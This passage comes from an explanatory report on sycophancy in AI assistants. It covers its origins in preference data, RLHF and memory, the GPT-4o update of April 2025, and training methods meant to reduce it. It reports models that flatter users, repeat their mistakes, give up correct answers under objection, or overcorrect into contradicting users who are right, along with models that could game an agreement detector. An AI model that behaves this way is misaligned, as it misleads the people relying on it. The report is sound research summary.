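Hospital prescribing software is the closest equivalent to an assistant that disagrees too often. It checks each order against a list of allergies, interactions and doses, and interrupts the clinician when something matches. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

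Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts. Clinicians overrode 53% of them, and reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. That works out to about 28 appropriate overrides and 25 inappropriate ones per 100 alerts.

*Alert fatigue* is the theory that needless warnings cause people to miss useful ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made the clinician 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. But newly introduced reminders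 didn't lose their effect over time, and a heavy workload alone didn't lower acceptance. Clinicians apparently tired of getting too many reminders at once or the same ones repeatedly, rather than of reminders in general.

The study was observational, and the reminders may fit badly for patients who trigger many of them. But if the 30% figure is roughly causal, it severely limits how much an assistant can gain by lowering its threshold. Suppose an assistant that usually raises one doubt per reply starts raising two, and users become 30% less likely to act on each. It would have to catch 43% more mistakes to get the same number corrected. Assistant A already catches 80% of wrong premises, so even catching all of them would be only a 25% increase, too little to make up the loss.

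Prescribing software differs from an assistant in ways that probably make fatigue worse. It applies fixed rules, often without the information that the patient has taken both drugs for years, and it uses the same wording each time. An assistant can take the patient's history into account if the user provides it, and can mention a minor doubt without stopping the work. It can also shorten a warning it has already given. If the baker has read that she will owe tax and asks for five more versions of the forecast, the assistant can keep the tax line in each and leave out the explanation.

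## Where assistants' tendency to agree comes from

The usual explanation is that AI assistants learn sycophancy from human judges, much as Prendergast's analyst learns to report what his manager expects. There is good evidence that judges tend to favour agreement. But researchers who have tested models at successive stages of training find that much of the tendency is present before training on preference data begins.

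### The standard account

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for this explanation. It first shows that five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, adapted their answers to the user. The assistants praised an argument or poem more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When users attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet if asked.

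All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked in that kind of feedback for the cause of their tendency to agree. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public preference data and had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and fit with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which reply the human judge had chosen. Its predictions were correct for 71% of the pairs not used to fit it, about the same accuracy as a large reward model trained on the same data.

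Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of the judges' choice. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so a reply that matched the user's beliefs would beat an otherwise similar one at most about 56% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. But a correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, though it scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The 95% figure may therefore reflect higher scores for detail as much as higher scores for agreement. Human judges without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction,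 though less often as the misconceptions got harder.

When Claude 2 was trained against this reward model with reinforcement learning, it gave more biased praise and repeated users' mistakes more often. Sharma and colleagues also tried *best-of-N* selection, which samples several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. With this method, the model repeated fewer mistakes and adopted fewer of users' wrong answers. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the researchers concluded that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

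### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI explained the update more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably added to the sycophancy.

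OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. The trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both depended on whether people liked the replies.

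OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish tests that removed one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. The account also complicates the standard explanation, because if the primary reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, reinforcement learning can reduce agreement as well as increase it.

### How optimisation amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which training increases agreement. Its analysis begins with a user who holds a false belief and a model that has not yet been through RLHF. If the model answered the same message many times, a share *s* of its replies would agree with the user and the rest would correct her.

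Let *r* be the reward model's score for a reply. RLHF rewards the assistant for high scores and penalises it for moving far from the starting model. The strength of the optimisation, *β*, is how much the scores count relative to that penalty. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the starting model's probability of each reply by *e*^(*βr*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

Let *M*₁ be the average of *e*^(*βr*) among the agreeing replies, and *M*₀ the average among the correcting ones. Training then changes the share of agreeing replies by

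Δ*s* = *s*(1 − *s*)(*M*₁ − *M*₀)/[*sM*₁ + (1 − *s*)*M*₀]

Agreement increases whenever *M*₁ is greater than *M*₀. More generally, it increases when agreement and the multiplier *e*^(*βr*) have a positive covariance among the starting model's replies, meaning that training tends to favour the replies that agree. Under weak optimisation, *e*^(*βr*) is roughly 1 + *βr*, so agreement increases if agreeing replies earn more reward on average than correcting ones. The increase is about *βs*(1 − *s*) times the difference in average reward.

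Suppose the starting model endorses the baker's belief about tax in 20% of its replies and corrects her in 80%. Suppose also that the reward model scores every endorsement 1 and every correction 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by *M*₁/*M*₀ = *e*^(0.5*β*).

| Strength of optimisation (*β*) | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Replies that agree with her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
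| 0.2 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 10 | 148 | 97% |

The same rewards would have much less effect on a model that endorsed her belief in only 1% of its replies, raising that rate to just 2.7% with *β* at 2. Optimisation reweights replies that the model already gives, so it can amplify a tendency to agree but cannot create one.

Average rewards can mislead when optimisation is strong, because *e*^(*βr*) grows so fast that a few outstanding replies dominate. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which every agreeing reply scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score very highly. If one correction in ten scores 3, perhaps because it explains the tax rule especially well, and the rest score 0, corrections average only 0.3. For a model that initially agrees 20% of the time, weak optimisation (*β* = 0.5) raises the rate to 23%, but stronger optimisation (*β* = 2) lowers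 it to 4%. This could be why best-of-N selection made the Claude model less sycophantic in some respects. The reward model scored bare corrections below endorsements but usually scored explained corrections above them, and picking the best of many replies would tend to find an explained one.

The difference in reward between agreeing and correcting replies comes from the judges' preferences. Reward models usually use the *Bradley–Terry* assumption that the gap between two replies' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one to the other. If judges prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is about 0.41. Agreeing replies get higher rewards on average if the average of these log-odds over all such pairs is positive.

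Weak optimisation can reduce agreement even when judges choose the agreeing reply more often than not, because a few strong judgements in favour of correction can outweigh many mild ones against it. Suppose judges choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the user is about to take a dangerous dose. They would choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it would be slightly negative (−0.09), so weak optimisation would reduce agreement.

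Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, though they didn't test it, that the bias is greatest when people rate replies to their own messages, because they may hold the misconceptions those messages contain. Thumbs-up ratings are collected this way.

Researchers tested whether reward models score agreement higher in practice. They took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or objects to a right one, and for each they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, publicly available reward models scored the endorsements higher on average. Best-of-N selection then increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

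On the remaining 60–70% of questions, the reward favoured correction, so the overall effect could be towards either agreement or correction, depending on how large the differences in reward are and how often the starting model agrees. The 30–40% figure is also rough, because Shapira and colleagues instructed a model to endorse or correct each mistake. The formula applies to replies given without such instructions, and an instructed endorsement may be more or less persuasive than one the model would have given otherwise.

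### How strongly judges favour agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured human judges' preferences in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used, crowdworkers acted as the user and chose the more helpful reply. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on replies to their own messages. Community Alignment collected judgements from people in five countries to study differences in values. The researchers used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user's claim, then compared the replies people had preferred with those they had not.

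| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Difference between more and less agreeable, in percentage points** | | | |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
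| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That conclusion fits HH-RLHF, where judges favoured agreement much more for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because voters there favoured agreement most for invalid claims about morals or personal conflicts. Their preference for agreement was also about twice as strong for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones (16.3 points versus 7.8).

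Chatbot Arena is the only one of the three collections in which people judged replies to messages they had sent for their own purposes, so its results are what one would expect if people are biased when they judge replies to their own messages. The results are not a clean test of this, because its two replies usually come from different models and its messages differ from those in the other collections.

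The results for HH-RLHF are closer to those of Sharma and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. When one reply was more agreeable than the other, judges chose it 59% of the time (a ratio of 35.5 to 24.9). Sharma and colleagues, who held other features equal, found that having any single feature gave a reply at most a 56% chance of being chosen. One team stressed that agreement was among the best predictors of judges' choices, and the other that its effect was small. Both are true because no single feature has much effect in these data.

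A small preference can have a large effect after training. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a 59% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36. If such a gap applied to the baker's belief, strong optimisation (*β* = 10) would raise the share of replies endorsing it from 20% to about 90%. A preference for agreeing with valid claims can do harm even when judges are careful, because a reward model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones may learn that agreement in general earns a higher score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they didn't train models on the judgements they examined, so its importance is unclear.

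### When a language model does the judging

Developers can also have a language model score the replies using a *rubric*, or written list of criteria. This removes the human judges, but the rubric's wording can still reward agreement. Without mentioning sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 desirable values. Its rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views, and its rubric for social harmony rewarded those that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

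The researchers trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each rubric, and trained other copies with rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites. The difference of 2.95 percentage points is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values. It was also still growing, up from 1.7 points after 500 steps.

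The researchers deliberately picked values that seemed likely to encourage agreement. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.9%, so about a third of the 2.95 points came from the opposite rubrics reducing agreement. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but gives little idea of how often developers' rubrics do.

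### What user profiles and memory add

Some agreement depends on what an assistant knows about the user when it answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message containing a doubtful claim, with or without a one-paragraph profile of its fictional sender. Placing the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

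A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect didn't come merely from having extra text in the prompt. The effect was weaker when a long series of questions about maths, science and coding came between the profile and the message. The models then agreed only 2.4 points more often than with no added text.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found much larger effects with real people. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, where the forum had blamed the writer in every case. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong.

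| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The memory profiles were summaries of the same conversations, yet in three models they had a far greater effect than the conversations themselves. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise the reply, which they supplied with each profile, may have mattered more than the facts about the student. If so, developers could keep an assistant's memory and change the instructions for using it. The 75-word limit on replies may also have inflated all the figures, because a model with little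 space may leave out its criticism.

When OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update, it said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. These two studies provide some evidence of one, although GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus agreed barely more when they had a profile of the user.

Personalisation can also change what a model says about politics. In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained policies in ways that students found closer to their own views, but only when the models could infer those views from the conversations.

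### Sycophancy at each stage of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become much more sycophantic when developers start using preference data, as they should if that data were the main cause of sycophancy. It studied three families of small models whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training. Of its three tests, SycEval measures caving, an opinion test measures how often a model sides with a user who has described their views, and an advice test measures unearned validation, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's framing.

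| Test | Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caving | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Caving | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Caving | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
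| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. Across all nine rows, scores rose by an average of 0.3 points. In the advice test, by contrast, scores rose by 27 to 35 points between pre-training and the end of supervised fine-tuning.

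Yang and colleagues emphasise that the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. That ratio understates how much preference training sometimes mattered. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on the opinion test, so a large part of every score doesn't reflect sycophancy. Tülu 3 gained 19.9 points on this test between pre-training and the end of preference training, and more than a third of that gain (7.2 points) came from preference training. OLMo 3's largest gain on the same test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, when its developers rewarded it for answers that a program could check. One wouldn't expect that kind of reward to favour flattery, and the study doesn't explain the gain.

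The researchers also found a pattern in each model's internal activations that corresponded to siding with the user, and measured how strongly different training examples produced it. Fine-tuning and preference examples produced it about equally on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four datasets with the highest scores in each family were all fine-tuning datasets.

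Those datasets tended to feature named characters and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly pick up friendliness. In all three families, the replies that judges preferred produced the pattern more strongly than the ones they rejected. The judges' choices therefore favoured sycophancy, as the standard account holds, even though preference training had little overall effect on the scores.

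### Two behaviours with different origins

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different things. They tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. In some tests, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. In others, the user objected after the model had answered.

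They also separated the influence of a claim from the model's confidence in its own answer. A model changes its answer only if the claim shifts the log-odds toward the alternative by more than the answer's lead. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the wrong one 20%, a lead of ln(60/20), or 1.1. A claim that shifts the log-odds by 1.5 will change its answer. If further training raises the right answer's probability to 95% and lowers the wrong one's to 1%, the lead grows to 4.6, and the same claim no longer changes the answer, although it still shifts the log-odds by 1.5. A tester who counted only changed answers would conclude that training had made the model less sycophantic.

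Models that had only been pre-trained already gave weight to claims in the prompt. They also ranked the sources of those claims much as the fully trained versions did, putting a professor, for example, above a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The order matched in 196 of 200 comparisons, ten for each model family on each set of questions. This supports the view that some deference comes from treating a claim as information. A model trained to predict human writing would have learned that a professor's answer is often right.

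When the user instead wrote only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models mostly kept their correct answers. Every model with further training dropped its correct answers more often, and most dropped even some they had been surest of. If the user named another answer in the objection, these models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same words came before the question.

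Models already caved to user objections after supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3, caving was worst at that stage and preference training reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. The results for pre-trained models cover only three families, because the pre-trained OLMo 2 stopped giving usable answers once the user objected. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and Lee found that models correct more of their mistakes after an objection when they can reason before answering.

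This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that pre-trained models caved more than the models later trained from them. The kind of objection may explain the difference, since some of SycEval's objections include made-up evidence, which gives a model more reason to switch than "Are you sure?" does. Tülu 3 began as the pre-trained version of Llama 3.1, which both teams tested. It caved in 59% of cases on SycEval, and Yao and colleagues found that it switched on about half of questions when the user named another answer. Pre-trained models are also hard to test in conversation because they often produce malformed replies.

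### Which explanations conflict

Across three families of these open models and three tests, preference training reduced sycophancy as often as it increased it, which conflicts with the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. The amplification result is consistent with this evidence because it predicts an increase only where agreement earns more reward, and the reward models gave correction the higher score on most of the questions tested. The result also assumes that the starting model sometimes agrees, as the studies of earlier stages found.

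The GPT-4o episode is compatible with both. OpenAI gave weight to users' ratings of replies to their own messages, and none of the open models in these studies had a comparable signal from hundreds of millions of users. The episode suggests that such ratings can make a model much more sycophantic, but not that they caused the sycophancy in other assistants.

The evidence is still disputed. Yao and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Blank and colleagues, which found that caving grows mainly during preference training. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 changed in opposite directions at that stage, so the effect probably depends on each developer's data and methods. These studies tested only small models stage by stage, and the companies behind the largest assistants don't publish copies of their models from each stage.

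The hardest question is where the fine-tuning examples got their sycophancy. Leading commercial models, which had already been through preference training, wrote many of the examples in the study by Yang and colleagues. If judges favored agreement during that training, a commercial model could learn to agree too readily, and a smaller model could pick up the habit by imitating its replies, before seeing any preference data. The smaller model's developer would then attribute the sycophancy to supervised fine-tuning, although it began with the judges' preferences in the commercial model's training.

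A developer could distinguish between these explanations by fine-tuning copies of one pre-trained model on replies to the same messages, with each copy trained on replies from people, from models with preference training, or from models without it. If only the replies from preference-trained models made the copies sycophantic, the cause would be human judgements. If replies written by people also did so, the cause would be how people ordinarily write when they are trying to be helpful, and better judges alone would not remove it.

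## Training assistants to disagree selectively

Developers can try to train out an assistant's tendency to agree, whatever its cause. The risk is that the assistant learns to distrust users in general, so it corrects more mistakes but also contradicts more people who are right.

### How correction overshoots

One early remedy was to fine-tune a model on made-up conversations in which it disagrees with false claims. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this on three open models with 7 billion parameters in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. In 1,000 cases where a model had answered wrongly, the user tentatively suggested the right answer. The fine-tuned models accepted it 35.2% (Llama 2), 27.4% (Mistral) and 46.7% (Qwen 2.5) of the time.

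Beigi and colleagues give no acceptance rate for the untreated models, so the size of the fall is unknown. Models told only to think step by step accepted 61–75% of the same corrections. The fine-tuning helped only modestly when users suggested a wrong answer, raising the share of right answers from 7–12% to 20–24%.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how training changes both errors, abandoning right answers and keeping wrong ones. Four open models answered questions from four datasets. If an answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" If it was wrong, the model received a note supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's opinion. The researchers then trained copies of each model to keep right answers under pressure, using *direct preference optimisation*, which teaches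 a model from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model.

This training reduced caving in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, it also made the model less likely to accept the note in at least one of its two forms. The worst case was Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset, where the model caved 33 percentage points less often but also used the note to correct its mistakes 49 to 54 points less often. In the remaining four combinations, all with Qwen3 8B, the training raised the caving rate by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Before training, that model had caved only 17% of the time on average.

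One-sided data can also teach the opposite habit, agreeing with users whether or not they are right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on arithmetic problems in which the user has the right answer and the model confirms it. The models learn to confirm wrong answers too. When every user in the data is right, always agreeing fits the examples as well as checking the answer does, and it is easier to learn.

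*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour without training. A researcher averages the model's activations when it agrees and when it disagrees, then adds the difference to the activations while the model writes its reply. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this on Llama 3 8B with users who took opposite sides of 25 topics. For example, one user preferred cats to dogs and another preferred dogs to cats. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, steering cut its agreement from 93% to about 9%, as intended. But its agreement with plainly true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by a fifth, to 72%.

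The model had already rejected at least 94% of the plainly false statements, so a test limited to those would have shown no harm. If a tenth of users' factual claims were false, about half of the model's disagreements over plain facts would have been warranted before steering, but only about a quarter afterwards. These results come from one small model. Buchan could not repeat the comparison on Mistral 7B because steering barely reduced its agreement.

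Instructions can also overshoot. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models contested yes-or-no questions and added remarks such as "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case". Their score is the base-10 logarithm of how many times more often a model answers yes when the user leans towards yes than when the user leans towards no. Zero means the user's leaning makes no difference, and a negative score means the model's answers shift away from the user's view.

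Claude Haiku 4.5 was contrarian even without an instruction not to be sycophantic. When users sounded certain, its average score was −0.35, meaning that it said yes less than half as often to users who were sure the answer was yes as to users who were sure it was no. Anthropic has said that it trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and that in testing this could feel excessive to the user. Adding the instruction made Haiku overcorrect further and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. The paper is inconsistent about Claude Opus 4.6, which it lists among the models that overcorrected even though it also reports that the model's score fell towards zero without reaching it.

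A longer prompt worked better. It gave the models ten examples of considering what they would say if the user had suggested the opposite or had suggested nothing. This brought the scores of four models close to zero, but Haiku still became more contrarian the more certain the user sounded, reaching −0.37. These questions have no right answers, so a score of zero doesn't show that a model's answers are good. A model that ignored users completely would also score zero, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model Bhalla and Gligorić checked for this, still responded to explicit evidence.

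Part of the problem may be that anti-sycophancy prompts usually address mistaken agreement but not mistaken disagreement. Shapira and colleagues included two such prompts in their study of whose claims models defer to. Both instruct the model to point out what is wrong, but neither instructs it to accept a claim that is correct.

### Pairing right users with wrong ones

The simplest correction is to train on users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, builds two examples from each question. In one, the user believes a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrects it. In the other, the user believes the right answer and the preferred reply confirms it. A model that always agrees or always disagrees gets half of the examples right, so a model has to check the answer to do better. After this training, sycophancy fell by 93%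 in Mistral 7B and by 46% in Gemma 2 2B.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal argued for this kind of balance in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024). They generated dialogues in which one model tried to persuade another, sometimes of the truth and sometimes of a mistake, and trained models to accept the truth and resist the mistakes. Models trained only to resist persuasion did poorly when they should have accepted it, and vice versa.

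Training a model both to resist pressure and to accept evidence helps, but not reliably. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on both goals at once, it gave in 26 points less often on the fact-checking questions and became slightly more willing to accept evidence. But in seven of the 16 combinations, the two abilities did not improve together. The two abilities seem to depend on many of the same parts of the model, much as deference to users shares some weights with deference to better sources.

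Balanced pairs also misrepresent how often users are wrong. Suppose both kinds of error are equally bad, and assistant A, with its *d*′ of 2.49, learns from such data that half of all premises are wrong. It would set its criterion at zero and dispute 89% of wrong premises and 11% of sound ones. If only 10% of real premises are wrong, it would disagree about 18.5% of the time, and fewer than half of its disagreements would be warranted. Its best disagreement rate under these conditions is 8%, and about 81% of its disagreements would then be warranted.

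A developer can correct for this by weighting wrong-user examples in proportion to *pB* and right-user examples in proportion to (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the real base rate, *B* the benefit of a correction and *C* the harm of an unwarranted contradiction. If *B* equals *C* and the base rate is 10%, right-user examples count nine times as much as wrong-user examples. For the drug dose, where *B* is nineteen times *C*, wrong-user examples count about twice as much. Extreme weights bring back the original problem, since a model that always agreed would receive 90% of the available reward when *B* equals *C*. It may be better to train on balanced pairs and adjust the threshold afterwards.

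### Penalising agreement with false premises

RLHF increases agreement where agreeing replies tend to earn more reward. In the paper that derives this result, Shapira and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false premise:

*r*′ = *r* − *λA*

Here *A* is 1 if the reply agrees and 0 if it doesn't. For a sound premise, the reward stays as it was. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

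*λ* = max{0, (1/*β*) ln(*M*₁/*M*₀)}

where *β* is the strength of the optimisation, and *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the averages of *e*^(*βr*) among agreeing and correcting replies. Of all the models that agree with the false premise no more often than the starting model did, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. It therefore disturbs the rest of the training as little as possible.

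In the earlier example, the reward model scored endorsements of the baker's belief 1 and corrections 0.5. The formula gives a penalty of 0.5, which exactly cancels that advantage. The trained model would still endorse her belief in 20% of its replies, as the starting model did, because this penalty only keeps training from raising the rate. Cutting the rate to 5% at *β* = 2 would require a penalty of about 1.28.

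The penalty must apply only to false premises. Suppose the starting model agrees with a sound premise in 95% of its replies and contradicts it in the other 5%, and the reward model again scores agreement 1 and contradiction 0.5. If the developer applied the penalty of 1.28 here too, the model would contradict the sound premise in 20% of its replies.

The method therefore requires labels showing which premises are false, and a detector for agreement in replies. Agreement is often implicit, as when the assistant gives the baker a forecast with no tax line. A model trained against a detector that misses such cases could learn to produce more of them. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when selecting the best of several replies.

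A quota for disagreement has the same fault as the unrestricted penalty. Suppose a developer wants assistant A to disagree in 25% of messages, twice its present rate. The developer gives it a bonus for every premise it contests and increases the bonus until the assistant reaches the target. The bonus multiplies the odds of contesting by the same factor whether the premise is wrong or sound. If the assistant treats all wrong premises alike and all sound ones alike, a factor of four is enough to reach 25%.

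| | Before the quota | With a 25% quota |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong premises contested, of 100 | 80 | 94 |
| Sound premises contested, of 900 | 45 | 157 |
| Share of disagreements that are warranted | 64% | 38% |

The assistant catches 14 more mistakes but also contradicts 112 more people who were right. The easiest thing for an assistant to learn under such a reward is a stock objection that fits almost any message.

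### Training for consistency

*Consistency training* teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the user has suggested one. In the older version, the developer records the model's reply to a plain question, then fine-tunes the model to give that reply when the question also contains a hint, such as "the answer is C". Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, do without recorded replies. The model being trained, called the student, writes its own reply to the question with the hint. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, sees only the plain question and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word. For each word, or fragment of a word, the training signal is

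*δ* = log *P*(student writes it, given the question and hint) − log *P*(teacher writes it, given the question alone)

A large *δ* marks a word that the student probably wrote because of the hint, and training makes such words less likely.

Across three open models, the share of answers matching the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 8.1% with the new version and to 11.2% with the older one. Much of the remaining 8.1% was ordinary error, since the suggestion itself accounted for only 1 to 3 percentage points. The older version also lowered one model's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while the new one kept them within about 7 points of their original values.

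Every hint in training and testing was wrong, so these results don't show what happens when users are right. A model that fully met the goal of consistency would ignore good suggestions as well as bad ones, even from users who know more than it does.

Consistency is a better goal when the two versions of a message contain the same evidence. An assistant should judge a plan the same way whether the user asks "Is this a good idea?" or "This is a good idea, right?" But its answer about a fuse should depend on whether the user has read the label, because reading the label gives the user evidence.

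### Rewarding reasoning that reaches the right answer

Beigi and colleagues propose SMART, a method that trains the model's reasoning instead of its readiness to disagree. The model starts with a question that contains a user's mistake, or with an objection to one of its correct answers, and generates many lines of reasoning. When the model is unsure how to begin the next step, the search tries more alternatives.

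Each reasoning step earns a reward equal to how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer, measured as *entropy*. A step that takes the model from an even split between two answers (1 bit of entropy) to 90% confidence in one of them (0.47 bits) earns a reward of 0.53 bits. Entropy also falls if the model becomes confident in the wrong answer, so training needs a further reward for a correct final answer. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rewarded reasoning more likely.

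The table gives the range across the three models. Without any suggestion from the user, they answered 48% to 57% of these questions correctly.

| Method | Right answers when the user suggests a wrong one | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7–12% | – |
| Prompt to think step by step | 4–9% | 61–75% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement | 20–24% | 27–47% |
| Reinforcement learning, final answer only | 28–37% | 36–50% |
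| SMART | 43–50% | 65–80% |

SMART did best at resisting wrong suggestions, and only the step-by-step prompt rivalled it at accepting right ones. This is surprising, because the training cases that Beigi and colleagues describe all involve a user who is wrong, so the model could have earned its rewards by ignoring users. A model trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer did reject at least half of the valid corrections. SMART's rewards for useful steps may have taught its model to work the problem out. The models are old and small, though, and the method needs questions with known answers, which excludes requests such as advice about a quarrel.

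### Editing reward models and attention heads

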